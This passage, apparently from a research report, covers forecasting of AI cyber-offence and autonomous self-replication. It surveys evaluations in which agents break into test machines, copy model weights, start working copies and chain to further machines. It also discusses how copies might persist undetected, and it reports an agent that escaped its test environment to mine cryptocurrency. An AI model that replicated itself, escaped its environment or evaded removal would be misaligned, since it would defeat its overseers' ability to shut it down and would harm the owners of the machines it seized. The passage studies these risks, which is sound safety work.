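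Three results are a small sample, and a random ordering of three tasks would be right one time in six. The individual tasks in Cybench and AISI's suite provide stronger evidence, but mostly about task length. Because short tasks also tend to be easier to check and simulate, the range results can't show which feature mattered most. A forecaster who knew only how long each task takes humans would probably have predicted the same order.

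The prediction that finding flaws would come early was also too broad. In Irregular's tests of finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Yet the same model took over Zero Energy in every completed run, so it can carry out a long intrusion but still can't find some flaws.

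A forecast based only on checkability would have missed how late models learn to find flaws in well-protected products, because a successful break-in can be confirmed immediately. A forecaster who also scored how often a system gets useful feedback could have put this skill near the end. Irregular's difficulty labels predicted performance poorly in the middle of the range, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%).

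The prediction that evading live defenders would come last remains untested. The flat evasion scores are consistent with it, but a 52% success rate means models can already do some of this work. Break-ins at real organisations don't settle the question either. Over the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, and these incidents weren't controlled tests against alert defenders. RAND also points out that tests of offence alone leave out the help AI gives defenders. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would allow the prediction to be tested.

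The three features could not have provided a date, and the available trends pointed to dates that were too late. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings. At AISI's November 2025 doubling rate, that would have taken until the end of 2028, and at its February 2026 rate, until about August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks on every attempt.

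Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model at cyber tasks, so this calculation exaggerates the error. But at the faster rate, even a model with four times Sonnet 4.5's horizon would have been projected to reach eight hours only in November 2026. AISI did not present its trends as forecasts, and its staff were also surprised. When the Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

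## Forecasting autonomous replication

An AI system can replicate autonomously if it can complete four stages without human help: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. The capability is considered dangerous because of the last stage, since no single company can switch off all the copies once they run on machines nobody is watching.

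Being able to replicate autonomously is a capability, but whether a system would try to is a separate question. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

Researchers disagree about which stages a system has to pass. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) sets out the definition used by METR, then called ARC Evals. It requires a system to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. It doesn't require the system to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al.,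 2025) notes that Anthropic used a variant that put more emphasis on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people.

How hard it is for an agent to obtain its own weights depends on whether they are public. An agent built on a model that anyone can download can simply download them. An agent built on a closed model would have to get the weights out of the developer's network or copy a different model instead.

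### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each agent one try at each of 12 tasks. They chose tasks that were easier than replication itself, so an agent that could replicate should have completed most or all of them.

The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs. All four found a password stored on a computer, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, two made a phone call through an online service, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open language model on a rented server, and writing a script to restart the agent if it stopped. The Claude agent's attempt at the restart script included a command that would have shut the agent down if its real program had been on that machine.

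Sorting the tasks by length would probably have predicted this order better than sorting them by checkability. The tasks that agents completed were mostly quick look-ups, while the others took many steps, and the agents often got stuck repeating the same failed action. Checkability doesn't explain the order, because checking whether a wallet works is about as easy as checking whether a password is right.

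The tests provide little evidence about whether agents can handle the parts of replication that depend on other people's rules. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks. This let them test the later steps, but it removed an obstacle that could remain after agents overcome the technical ones.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

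### Estimating a success rate close to zero

An agent that always fails a task might be close to succeeding or far from it. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure how close agents were. Their tasks tested replication skills such as setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address, although Phuong described replication as "perhaps one of the less likely threat models" in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*.

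Their first method divided a task into milestones. The researchers started the agent at each milestone with the earlier ones already completed for it, then combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each one time in 20, so that it completes the task one time in 400. The agent would have a 78% chance of failing all of 100 attempts at the whole task. If it instead made 100 attempts at each milestone, the researchers would expect about five successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

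The method gives an upper limit on an agent's chance of success even if the agent fails every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that, for the four-milestone task on which Gemini 1.0 models failed all their attempts, the DeepMind team put the chance of success in a single full attempt below one in 2,700. That limit depends on how likely the team assumed success was before the test.

The second method measured how much help an agent needed. At each step the model proposed several actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert chose the first one that would make progress. If the expert chose action number i_j at step j, the estimated chance of completing the task alone was

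P = the product over all steps of 1 / (i_j(i_j + 1))

Choosing the first action multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and choosing the third multiplies it by 1/12. This method is flawed because even a step the agent would always get right halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no help with ten easy steps would appear to have a 0.1% chance of finishing.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten general tasks, most of them with GPT-4o. It ran each whole task 100 times to find the true success rate. The expert-help estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates.

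The milestone estimates were accurate when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The true success rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for just one task. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low because agents sometimes reached the answer while skipping a milestone, and seven of the ten true rates fell outside the interval. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict sequence of steps, which favours the method, so it may do worse on more open-ended tasks.

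When a capability is dangerous, underestimating a system's current chance of success is worse than overestimating it, because the predicted date will be too late. Under METR's definition of replication, a system earns money and buys computing power, but an obvious shortcut is to break into other people's machines, which requires no money. An estimate that multiplies in a low chance of earning money would leave out this route.

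### From separate skills to a working copy

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, has 20 task families in four areas: obtaining resources, copying model weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is lenient because a system that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench scored the skills separately, so it didn't test whether a model could combine them.

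Success rates in AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A single average like this can't show which stages of replication improved.

Other researchers tested the later stages together. Pan and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, made the agent break into the second machine first. The target machines had one simple flaw and no defences. Closed models can't access their own weights, so agents running on them copied an open model's weights instead. The table shows how many attempts reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused.

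| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target machine | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights copied to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Copy started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

For Opus 4, the biggest obstacle was copying the weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed that, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started answered requests. With Opus 4.6, 29 of 34 did, which accounts for most of the jump from 16% to 81% in three months. Someone who looked only at the last row in November 2025 would have thought the capability was much further away than it was.

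The first row mainly shows that the targets were easy to break into. Against well-defended machines, breaking in could be the last stage to arrive instead of the first. So the table is better evidence about the order of the installation steps than about whether breaking in comes before or after them.

In a further test, a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help. The researchers had planted a flaw in each target and given the agent the target's address, but the agent had to find the flaw itself. They expect the main bottleneck outside the test to be finding machines that are vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

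### Fifteen television boxes

A smaller model can run on far more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of models on cheap household devices, including a model with 26 billion parameters split across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that this setup ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

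Anthropic tested copying separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller models completed individual steps but couldn't carry out the full sequence. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A test of a single generation could therefore underestimate what a chain of copies can do.

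Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. He is right that this falls well short of replication in the real world, and Anthropic's researchers call the results an upper bound. But the test gives evidence about whether agents can copy and install themselves once they have access.

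Zhou and Freeman also forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They extrapolated from a trend and didn't use task features. Even if the forecast comes true, it will only show that small models can spread between unprotected devices in a simplified test.

All these results come from machines that researchers set up for the tests. Outside such tests, there is little evidence of autonomous replication. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining cryptocurrency is an attempt to obtain resources, but the article doesn't say that the agent copied itself. Saxton quotes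 Anthropic's researchers, who wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Did the technical stages arrive first?

The features discussed earlier suggest an order for the stages. The table separates money from computing power because a system can obtain computing power without paying for it.

| Stage | When the system learns whether it worked | What it needs for practice | Who can refuse or interrupt it |
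|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain money | After days or weeks | Customers and a payment system | Customers, banks |
| Obtain computing power | At once | A realistic hosting company, or machines to break into | Hosting companies, machine owners |
| Obtain weights | At once | A download site, or a copy of a guarded network | Nobody for open models, the developer for closed ones |
| Install a working copy | At once, because the copy answers or doesn't | A spare machine | Nobody, once the system controls the machine |
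| Keep it running | Late, when someone removes it | Weeks of realistic owners and defenders | Machine owners, hosting companies, police |

Downloading an open model and installing a copy should come first, and earning money and keeping copies running should come last. The results for installation fit this prediction. In 2023 none of METR's four agents could install an open language model on a rented server, but by early 2026 Opus 4.6 could usually break into a simple target and install one there.

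The evidence on the late stages is much weaker. METR supplied accounts, and Palisade and Anthropic supplied the machines. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies, while the last one was still working. Nobody was trying to remove any of the copies. RepliBench covers obtaining resources and persisting, but only as separate exercises.

This gap in the evidence exists because stages that need real banks or weeks of active defenders are hard to simulate. Models therefore get little practice at them, and evaluators struggle to test them. As a result, published results don't distinguish between a stage that models can't do and one that nobody has properly tested. The technical stages were certainly the first shown to have arrived, but this doesn't establish that they arrived first.

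A forecast of autonomous replication as a whole must also allow for different routes. If a system has to rent computing power, when the capability arrives relative to others depends mainly on payment and identity checks, and further progress in installing copies will make little difference. If the system can break into machines instead, the obstacles are finding suitable targets and surviving attempts to remove it. A forecaster should estimate the probability that each route works, and then the probability that at least one does. Multiplying the probabilities of all the stages together would repeat the error that Højmark and colleagues found.

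A population of copies grows if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it, so a 50% success rate has no special significance here. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33% against simple targets, that takes just over three attempts per copy, and at a rate of 6% it takes about 17. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes this effect in an isolated virtual network, where individual attacks often failed but the copies kept trying until one worked. How long a copy survives may therefore matter as much as its skill, and that depends heavily on how quickly people notice it. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each and moved very large files, which a careful owner could detect.

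### A weaker forecast than for cyber-offence

Forecasters of cyber-offence have dozens of tasks with human completion times, so they can check whether models solve the short ones first. Replication has far fewer tasks, and its main tests report success rates without timing skilled people on the same work. Forecasters therefore cannot use these tests to calculate a time horizon, or to work out how many times it must double before a model can keep its copies running for a month.

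The pass condition for replication is also less settled than the one for AISI's simulated networks, which a model either takes over or doesn't. The arrival date for replication therefore depends on the definition. If a model only has to copy itself to a machine it can already use, the capability had arrived by March 2025. If the model has to break into weakly protected machines and leave copies that do the same, the capability had arrived by May 2026. METR's definition requires the system to earn its own money and adapt when its plans fail, and no one had shown this by October 2026.

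There may also be fewer new results. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety framework, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and had dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Developers that don't need a result before a release have less reason to build the slow, expensive tests that the late stages require.
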